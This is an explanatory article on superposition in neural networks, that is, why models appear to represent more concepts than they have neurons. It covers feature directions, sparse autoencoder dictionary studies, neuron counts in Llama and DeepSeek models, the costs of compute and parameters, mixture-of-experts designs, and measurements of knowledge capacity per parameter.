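# Why neural networks have more concepts to represent than neurons: compute, parameters and shared capacity

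## What are neurons, features and superposition?

In artificial neural networks, superposition means storing more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Each concept is then represented by a pattern spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many concepts. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, and is meant to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one such neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no subtle property shared by cats and cars that would explain this.

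The usual explanation is that a network has a limited number of neurons but can use many more concepts. Most of these concepts come up rarely, so letting them share neurons hurts the network's performance less than leaving them out.

### Layers, neurons and parameters

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. The numbers a layer computes are called its activations. Together they form the layer's activation vector, and the number of activations is the layer's width, written m. A neuron is the unit of a layer that computes one activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The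 weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with each input.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that entry in its vocabulary, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and in a transformer "neuron" normally means a unit of a feed-forward layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) states that the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and that a feed-forward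 layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically. A feed-forward layer is different because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate stands for without one.

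### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog". It has a value on every input, which is zero when the property is absent. A more exact definition is hard to give. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and leaned towards defining features as properties that a sufficiently large model would each represent with a dedicated neuron. The looser definition is safer here, because theirs assumes that features lack their own neurons only because the model is too small, which is a large part of what we would have to show to support the economic explanation.

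The linear representation hypothesis concerns the way feature values turn into activations. In the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, each feature has a direction, that is, a vector w with m coordinates, and the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

with one term for each of the F features, where f₁ is the value of the first feature, and so on. The features may be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from their values to the activations, has to be linear.

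Take the sentence *Ce chien m'agace* ("This dog annoys me") and three features: the text is in French (value 1), it mentions a dog (value 1), and it expresses irritation (value 0.6). Suppose that the stream has width 4 and that the directions are

- French: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- dog: (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- irritation: (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

Scaling each direction by its value and adding the results gives (1.3, 0.3, 0.7, −0.3). None of these four numbers alone represents French or dogs, but we can recover each feature's value from the whole vector. For irritation, we multiply the vector by the irritation direction coordinate by coordinate and add the products. This operation, called the dot product, gives 0.65 + 0.15 − 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.6. The answer is exact because the three directions are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Any operation that recovers a feature's value from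 the activations is called a readout. This readout needs no addition to the architecture, because every neuron starts by computing a weighted sum, which is a dot product. For this reason, *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) describes a transformer's weight vectors as collections of feature probes.

There are some reasons to expect linear representations. Elhage and colleagues point out that most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, so later layers can directly access information stored linearly. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analysed a simplified model of next-word prediction and concluded that the training objective and the bias of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce error) together favour linear representations. The best-known evidence is older and comes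 from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is limited, because when Guha repeated the test on a transformer's embeddings, "queen" was among the forty nearest tokens but not the first.

The hypothesis has exceptions and more than one version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examines representations with several dimensions, such as the circle that researchers have found for the months of the year in language models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ on when two representations count as the same. The weighted sum is an approximation, but it is enough for comparing the number of concepts with the number of neurons.

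### Two ways for a neuron to be polysemantic

A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a small example to show that a neuron can be polysemantic even when its layer has not run out of room.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has as many neurons as features. For example, if we ignore the nonlinear function, a layer could use one neuron's activation for the value of a French feature and a second neuron's activation for the value of a dog feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes French (0.71, 0.71) and dog (−0.71, 0.71). A French text about cats now changes both activations, and so does an English text about a dog, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular,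 so each feature's value can still be read exactly, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

A plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, and a layer of width m has room for m. If five features share a plane, some of their directions must overlap, and rotating them doesn't help because it leaves the angles between them unchanged. If the five point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the dot product of two neighbours is 0.31 and that of two directions further apart is −0.81. So when only the second feature is active, with value 1, a dot product along the first feature's direction gives 0.31 instead of zero. This error, called interference, comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the one being read.

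Interference adds noise when features are unrelated, but it can help when they tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia text. They found that words that often appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can end up with overlapping directions, so that each helps the network reconstruct the other.

Overlap alone does not make a useful code. If French and dog had the very same direction, a value of 1 along it could mean either, and nothing could tell them apart. The definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues therefore has two parts:

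1. *Overlap.* Every feature in the set has a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set.
2. *Recoverability.* A single decoder, meaning one fixed procedure for all the features, reads each feature's value back from the activations to within a stated tolerance.

R² measures recovery. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The rotated pair fails the first part, no matter how polysemantic its neurons look. Strictly, a set of overlapping features can meet both parts even when it has no more than m features. But superposition ordinarily means having more recoverable features than dimensions, and this is the case that matters for scarcity.

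How accurately features can be recovered from superposition depends heavily on the decoder. The survey's smallest example represents two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, +1 and −1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative one the second, so a ReLU decoder can separate them. It fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. At p = 0.01, its R² for each feature is about 0.99, while the best linear decoder's R² never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested this layer with only a linear decoder might conclude that it represented neither feature well.

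### From distributed representations to superposition

The idea that concepts might share units is much older than transformers. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit per entity, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They argued that distributed representations use the network efficiently. They also acknowledged that overlapping patterns can interfere with each other. Perpendicular patterns would prevent this entirely, but overlap lets a network apply something it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas without further training.

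The term "distributed" covers two ideas, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls composition and superposition. Suppose a network must represent sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code needs eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, and no directions overlap. A dense code needs only four, because four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen possible patterns, one for each object. The dense code uses the fewest neurons, but a linear readout can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes, and the code relies on the objects not appearing together. Features that combine more freely leave less room for superposition. Olah adds that the two strategies can coexist when only a few features are active at a time. The economic argument depends mostly on this condition, called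 sparsity.

The first observation of superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of came from work on word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. They approximated the vectors for the separate meanings using sparse coding, a method that rebuilds each word's vector from a few directions chosen from a larger learned set.

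In one layer of the vision model InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, they found the car feature spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They suggested that spreading the feature this way frees neurons for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* turned these suggestions into a general hypothesis in 2022. It proposed that networks store more features than they have neurons by using almost perpendicular directions, and that the resulting interference is tolerable because the features are rarely active together. A layer would then behave like a noisy version of a much wider one in which every feature has its own neuron. The paper also demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data with known features.

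### The argument from scarcity

The economic explanation holds that neurons are polysemantic because networks are short of them. Polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish this, since they can have other causes, of which a rotation is only the simplest. The explanation needs six premises:

1. **Concepts outnumber neurons.** A model that does its task well has a use for more features than its layers have neurons.
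2. **Neurons cost.** Each additional neuron brings parameters to store and, in an ordinary network, arithmetic to perform on every input, so designers cannot simply widen the layers until the shortage disappears.
3. **Overlapping storage is possible.** A layer of width m can hold many more than m directions that overlap only slightly, and a decoder can still read the features.
4. **It beats omission when features are rare.** If few features are active at once, the errors from interference cost less than representing only m features and dropping the rest.
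5. **Networks can compute with it.** Later layers can use overlapping features to work out new ones, without first giving each its own neuron.
6. **Training finds it.** Gradient descent actually reaches such arrangements, and reaches them because they relieve the shortage.

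## How many concepts does a model need, and how many neurons does it have?

The economic explanation starts from the premise that concepts outnumber neurons. The number of neurons is easy to find for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters. The number of concepts is much harder to establish, and researchers have estimated it from the text that models learn from and from auxiliary networks fitted to a model's activations.

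### Neurons in a dense model and in a mixture of experts

A dense network runs every neuron on every input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the dimensions of six dense language models, among them Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. This model has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, which makes

80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neurons.

The other five models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons. Llama's residual stream has a width m of 8,192 and is narrower than its feed-forward layers.

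A mixture-of-experts model divides each feed-forward layer into blocks of neurons called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 61 layers. Each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert that always runs, and each expert has 3,072 neurons:

61 × 385 × 3,072 = 72,145,920 neurons.

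Only the shared expert and six routed experts run on each token, so 61 × 7 × 3,072 = 1,311,744 neurons are active. The model stores thirty times as many neurons as Llama but uses fewer for each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the dimensions of a newer, smaller model of the same kind.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 61 | 40 |
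| Width of the residual stream (m) | 8,192 | 7,168 | 5,120 |
| Neurons per layer | 28,672 | 1,182,720 | 887,040 |
| Neurons per layer that run on a token | 28,672 | 21,504 | 16,128 |
| Neurons in the whole model | 2,293,760 | 72,145,920 | 35,481,600 |

In all three models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. Such a neuron is slightly more elaborate than the basic kind, but it still produces a single activation, so it counts as one neuron.

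The last row is the number of concepts that could each have a neuron somewhere in the model. The real limit is lower, since many neurons do intermediate work, and a concept that several layers use may need neurons in each. The residual stream's width, m, is a much tighter limit. If the stream carries more than m features at one point in the model, some of their directions must overlap, however many neurons the adjacent layers have.

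The DeepSeek models complicate this limit a little because they keep four parallel residual streams for each token. In V4-Pro, the four streams together hold 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers, but each layer works on a mixture of the streams that has only 7,168 numbers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) studies how layers read from and write to these streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same family.

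### The long tail of text

A few things come up often in text, and many come up rarely. In many collections, the nth most common item appears roughly 1/n times as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) speculates that the concepts inside a language model may also follow this law.

A calculation shows what this would mean for a model that gave each concept its own dimension. Suppose that there are a million concepts and that they follow Zipf's law exactly. The share of all mentions that goes to the n most common concepts is then

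(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

For n = 8,192, the width of Llama's residual stream, this is about 9.6 ÷ 14.4, or 67 per cent. The model would have no dimension for the concept in the remaining third of mentions. With ten million concepts, that share would rise to 43 per cent.

Rare concepts still come up often enough for a model to learn them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 33,000 times.

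Test results also suggest that representing the tail helps models. *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4-Pro with the smaller V4-Flash, which has 43 × 257 × 2,048 = 22,632,448 neurons. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, V4-Pro scores 90.1 and V4-Flash scores 88.7. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of particular facts, they score 55.2 and 30.1. The larger model's advantage is much greater on the test that depends on knowing many separate facts. This evidence is loose because the models also differ in depth and width. Size also doesn't explain everything, since the older DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but scores slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified, at 28.3.

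A model also doesn't need a separate feature for everything it knows, since it can combine features, as in the compositional code for coloured shapes. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could represent New York City with two features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". In principle, twenty yes-or-no features could distinguish a million things, so the number of things a model knows sets only a very low minimum on how many features it needs. To learn how many features a model actually uses, researchers have to examine its activations.

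### Fitting a dictionary to a model

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few of many directions. Its units are called latents. Each latent computes its value a from the activation vector h in the same way as a ReLU neuron. It also has a direction d, and the rebuilt vector is the weighted sum

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

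where b is a constant vector. The version that Templeton and colleagues used is trained to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + a₃|d₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents that keeps most of them at zero on any one token. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ. The full set of directions is called a dictionary. If the linear representation hypothesis is right and training goes well, each latent should correspond to one of the model's features.

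In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a dictionary of 16 million latents to GPT-4. The same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic fitted three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In their dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the vectors rebuilt from them explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

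Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of ten million tokens. By this test, about 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. The test is crude for rare concepts, since a latent for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead.

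Work on open models in 2026 has often used far smaller dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Google's Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Meta's Llama-3-8B, both 32 times the width of the model's residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries with about 16,000 latents for each of a model's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total.

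### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered Sonnet's knowledge. They gave the model a prompt that mentioned a concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each responded to. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

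The missing concepts tended to be rare. The researchers examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name, and estimated how common each was by searching for the word in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept was likely to have one was similar in all four categories.

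This frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the number of live latents. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the share of tokens at which the concept appeared, multiplied by the number of live latents, was slightly below 1. When Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance of inclusion against this product, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, had about an even chance of containing a concept that appeared a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

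Zipf's law would produce this relationship if dictionaries captured the most common concepts first, because a concept ten times further down the frequency list is ten times rarer. But Templeton and colleagues could not tell how much of this pattern of missing rare concepts came from Sonnet itself and how much came from fitting the dictionaries, because the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own.

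An experiment with artificial data suggests that fitting a dictionary can produce such a pattern by itself. Korznikov and colleagues generated activation vectors of width 100 from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on more than 6 per cent of the vectors and others on only a few in a million. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction. Three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all recovered features were among the most frequent. The reconstructions still accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. A dictionary can therefore miss a concept that the activations contain.

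Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. They expected that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

### What the size of a dictionary measures

The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, so a large dictionary doesn't show that a model uses a large number of concepts. The three sizes in the Sonnet study (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵) are powers of two, which are convenient for computers. The number of live latents is less arbitrary, but it also grew from each dictionary to the next, with no sign of levelling off. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training would leave fewer latents dead, so this number also depends partly on method.

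Some of the growth comes from feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also include latents for new subjects. For example, the two larger ones contained a group of latents for earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing like them in the same region of the smallest. The added latents are therefore a mixture of new concepts and finer divisions of old ones, and nobody has measured the proportions for a whole dictionary.

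A dictionary can have a lower loss with more latents than the model has features. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" and "prison" along perpendicular unit vectors, and both features have the value 1 when the text mentions Alcatraz. A dictionary with a latent for each feature can rebuild the activation vector exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal between the two directions can also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of only λ√2, or about 1.41λ. If Alcatraz comes up often enough and there are latents to spare, giving it its own latent lowers the loss, even though the model has no separate feature for it.

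Templeton and colleagues found a latent for Alcatraz. It may correspond to a feature that Sonnet uses, or it may be a combination of this kind, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

One response is that most latents seem to make sense. If people can describe what a latent responds to, and changing its value changes the model's output in the expected way, it seems reasonable to count it as a concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested this reasoning by training dictionaries that could learn only in part. In one version, the directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could learn only when each latent should be active. In another, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could move, but each had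 to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (For directions of length one, cosine similarity is just the dot product.)

On several tests these dictionaries came close to fully trained ones:

- **Describing latents.** One language model described a latent from texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which new texts would do so. The average accuracy was 0.88 for soft-frozen dictionaries and 0.90 for fully trained ones of the same type, where guessing would give 0.50.
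- **Detecting a concept with one latent.** Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.70 in one comparison, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.
- **Editing.** This test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. Soft-frozen dictionaries equalled or beat the fully trained ones, which scored 0.72 to 0.74. Dictionaries with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

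The dictionaries differed more clearly in reconstruction. In one comparison, a fully trained dictionary explained 85 per cent of the variance, a soft-frozen one 79 per cent and one with fixed random directions 58 per cent.

The soft-frozen dictionaries, which produced the closest matches, are not entirely random. A direction of length one that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is large enough to carry substantial real structure. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, and leave open whether sparse autoencoders can find real features. Their criticism still matters for counting concepts, because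 it means that good scores on these tests do not show that 12 million live latents are 12 million features.

### A lower bound

In principle, even the largest Sonnet dictionary could come from a model with no more features than dimensions. Sonnet's width is not public, but a model as wide as Llama-3.1-70B could have 8,192 features along perpendicular directions. These would form 8,192 × 8,191 ÷ 2 = 33,550,336 pairs, almost exactly the number of latents in the dictionary. If every latent stood for one of these pairs, the model would not need superposition.

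This is an extreme case, and the Sonnet results make it hard to believe. Reducing 12 million live latents to 8,192 features would require an average of more than 1,400 latents per feature, but the San Francisco latent split into only eleven. If every feature had eleven latents, there would be about a million features. A million is plausible for one layer of a large model, but it isn't a proven minimum because the estimate relies on a single example.

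The vocabulary gives a smaller number that doesn't depend on a dictionary. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) explains that a standard transformer has a learned direction for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's direction with the final activation vector. Each score is a linear readout of how likely the text is to continue with that token, which is a property of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a width of 7,168, so it has roughly 18 token directions per dimension, and most of them must overlap.

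If we count these properties as features, the model computes far more features from its final vector than the vector has dimensions. The count is more than four times the number of neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-70B. But this count also has a weakness, because the 128,000 scores all depend on the same 7,168 numbers and cannot vary independently. The model may compute many of them by combining a smaller set of features, such as "the next word is a noun" and "the next word names an animal".

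The evidence for the first premise is therefore strong if we compare the number of concepts with the width of the residual stream, fairly strong if we compare it with the number of neurons in one layer of a dense model, and much weaker if we compare it with the number of neurons in a whole model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has six times as many neurons as the largest Sonnet dictionary has live latents, although that dictionary covers only one point in a different model. If most of those latents are splits or combinations, even the 2.3 million neurons of Llama-3.1-70B might be enough to give each feature at that point its own neuron.

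## Why not give every concept its own neuron?

A language model could avoid interference by having a separate neuron for each concept. The second premise of the economic explanation is that this would take too much compute and too many parameters.

### What a neuron costs

Llama and the DeepSeek models use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the m numbers in the residual stream, which takes 2m weights. It then adds its activation to the stream along its own direction, which takes another m weights. Ignoring biases, each neuron has 3m parameters, or 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 in a model of width 4,096.

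For each token, the neuron uses each of these parameters in one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates that a whole transformer performs about two operations per parameter per token, plus a usually small number for attention. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the same rule for large models. By this rule, our neuron requires 24,576 operations per token.

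Suppose that a model uses ten million concepts at one point, slightly fewer than the number of live latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary. A layer with a neuron for each would have

10,000,000 × 12,288 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹¹ parameters

and would perform about 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations on every token.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a real model of this width. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so the neurons in one layer have about 176 million parameters. The layer of dedicated neurons would have 700 times as many, or 15 times the 8 billion parameters in the whole model. If all 32 layers needed ten million neurons, the total would be 3.9 trillion parameters.

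These figures assume that each neuron connects to every coordinate of the stream. Weight-sparse models, which remove most connections, can have cheaper neurons.

### Rare concepts in a dense network

A dense network computes every neuron on every token, but most concepts are absent from most tokens. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models have information about several of their paper's authors, who presumably come up far less than once per million tokens. Even if an author came up once per million tokens, a neuron for that author would perform 25 billion operations for each token on which it was useful. By comparison, all of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons and attention layers together perform about 16 billion operations per token.

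The waste is just as large for the layer as a whole. If 300 of our ten million concepts were active at a time, roughly the number the Sonnet dictionaries suggest, 99.997 per cent of the layer's arithmetic would go to neurons whose concepts were absent.

If the ten million concepts instead shared Llama's 14,336 neurons, the layer would still perform only 350 million operations per token, however many concepts it represented, but the concepts would interfere with one another. The basic argument for sharing is that it saves computation, which assumes that the network runs every neuron for every token.

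### Running only the neurons that are needed

Conditional computation weakens the case against giving every concept its own neuron, because a network can have more neurons without running more of them on each token. One mixture-of-experts model listed in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* has 48 layers, each with 128 experts of 768 neurons, and runs eight experts per layer on each token. It has 4.7 million neurons, ten times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, but uses 3.4 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters on each token, less than half as many as Llama uses. Each neuron also needs fewer parameters and less compute than one in Llama, because the model's residual stream is half as wide.

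Suppose we could take this to its limit and run only the neurons whose concepts are present. The layer of dedicated neurons would then need less arithmetic than a real layer:

| Layer of width 4,096 | Neurons | Parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| Dedicated neurons, all running | 10,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Dedicated neurons, 300 running | 10,000,000 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10⁶ |

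Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that, in this limiting case, sharing neurons among concepts would probably no longer be the best arrangement. In their view, the fundamental constraint is the amount of computation, and the number of neurons matters only because more neurons require more computation in ordinary architectures.

Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and each appears on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the other. In a dense network, replacing this neuron with one for cats and one for cars doubles the compute. If neurons use compute only when they are active, the shared neuron runs on 1.99 per cent of tokens, while the dedicated neurons run on 1 per cent each, or 2 per cent in total. The difference comes from tokens that involve both cats and cars, which are also the tokens on which the shared neuron would confuse them. In this case, dedicated neurons remove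 the interference and use almost no extra compute.

Elhage and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison of how much different arrangements reduced the loss relative to how often their neurons were active. By this measure, superposition at best approached dedicated dimensions. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than dense ones. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports this pattern in toy models, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) in language models.

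They considered the limiting case too optimistic, partly because it takes computation to determine which neurons to run. Normally, this means computing each neuron's weighted sums. In a gated neuron, these sums account for two thirds of the arithmetic, so skipping the rest when the neuron is inactive saves only a third. A useful router must identify the right neurons with much less computation.

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) describes a layer that comes close to the limiting case. It has 1,048,576 experts, each a single neuron, and runs at most 128 of them on a token. Every neuron has a key, a vector that the router compares with a query computed from the token's activations. Comparing the query with a million keys would take a lot of compute, so each key combines two halves, one from each of two lists of 1,024. The router splits the query in the same way and finds the 16 best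 matches in each list. A key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the 16 best keys must be among the 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of these matches. Eight such searches, each with its own query, select up to 128 neurons.

He replaced the middle feed-forward layer of small language models with this layer and compared them with other designs at equal training compute, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At the larger of two compute budgets, perplexity on web text was 18.3 for the dense model, 17.1 for a model with 128 large experts and 16.5 for the model with a million tiny ones. In a separate test, He kept the number of active neurons at 128 and enlarged the pool from about 16,000 neurons to a million. Perplexity fell from 23.5 to 20.6, with no clear sign of levelling off, and the model used essentially every neuron in the pool. So extra neurons remain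 useful when they add little arithmetic.

He did not test whether each neuron in his model represents one concept. The neurons also share parts of the router, since each half-key belongs to 1,024 different neurons. Large models are still far from this design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs one in 55 of the neurons in a layer, whereas our example would run one in 33,000. There may also be a limit to how sparse a good model can be. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fitted a formula to models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that performance suffers when too small or too large a share of the model is active.

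### What a parameter can store

Conditional computation saves arithmetic but not memory. A computer has to store all 1.2 × 10¹¹ of our layer's parameters whether it runs ten million neurons or 300, and at two bytes each they take up about 246 gigabytes. Parameters are therefore a second limited resource, which raises the question of whether a dedicated neuron would be a good use of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a parameter can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and trained models from scratch on short biographies of them. Because the facts are random, a model cannot work them out and has to store them.

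The unit of measurement is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A birth city chosen at random from 200 takes log₂200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and a birth date in this data set takes 16. The six attributes together take 47.6 bits per person. If training narrows a person's birth city from 200 equally likely candidates to 25, the model has learned three bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up this reduction in uncertainty over everyone in the data:

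bits per parameter = N × [(log₂N₀ − name loss) + (log₂S₀ − attribute loss)] ÷ P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and P the number of parameters. The losses are the model's remaining uncertainty per person, in bits.

When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for deep and shallow models with one million to half a billion parameters. With 100 appearances per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer, although the mixture-of-experts model used just 8.8 per cent of its parameters on each token. Storage therefore depends mainly on a model's total number of parameters, even when the amount of arithmetic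 depends on how many it uses per token.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used data with even less structure. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so models seem to use little of the added precision for storage.

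Some of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter comes from how capacity is measured. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's and measured the same models both ways. For models trained at ordinary 16-bit precision, a method like Morris and colleagues' gave estimates 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as one like Allen-Zhu and Li's. They attribute the excess to information about individuals that the six biographical attributes leave out, and could not determine which estimate better reflects factual knowledge.

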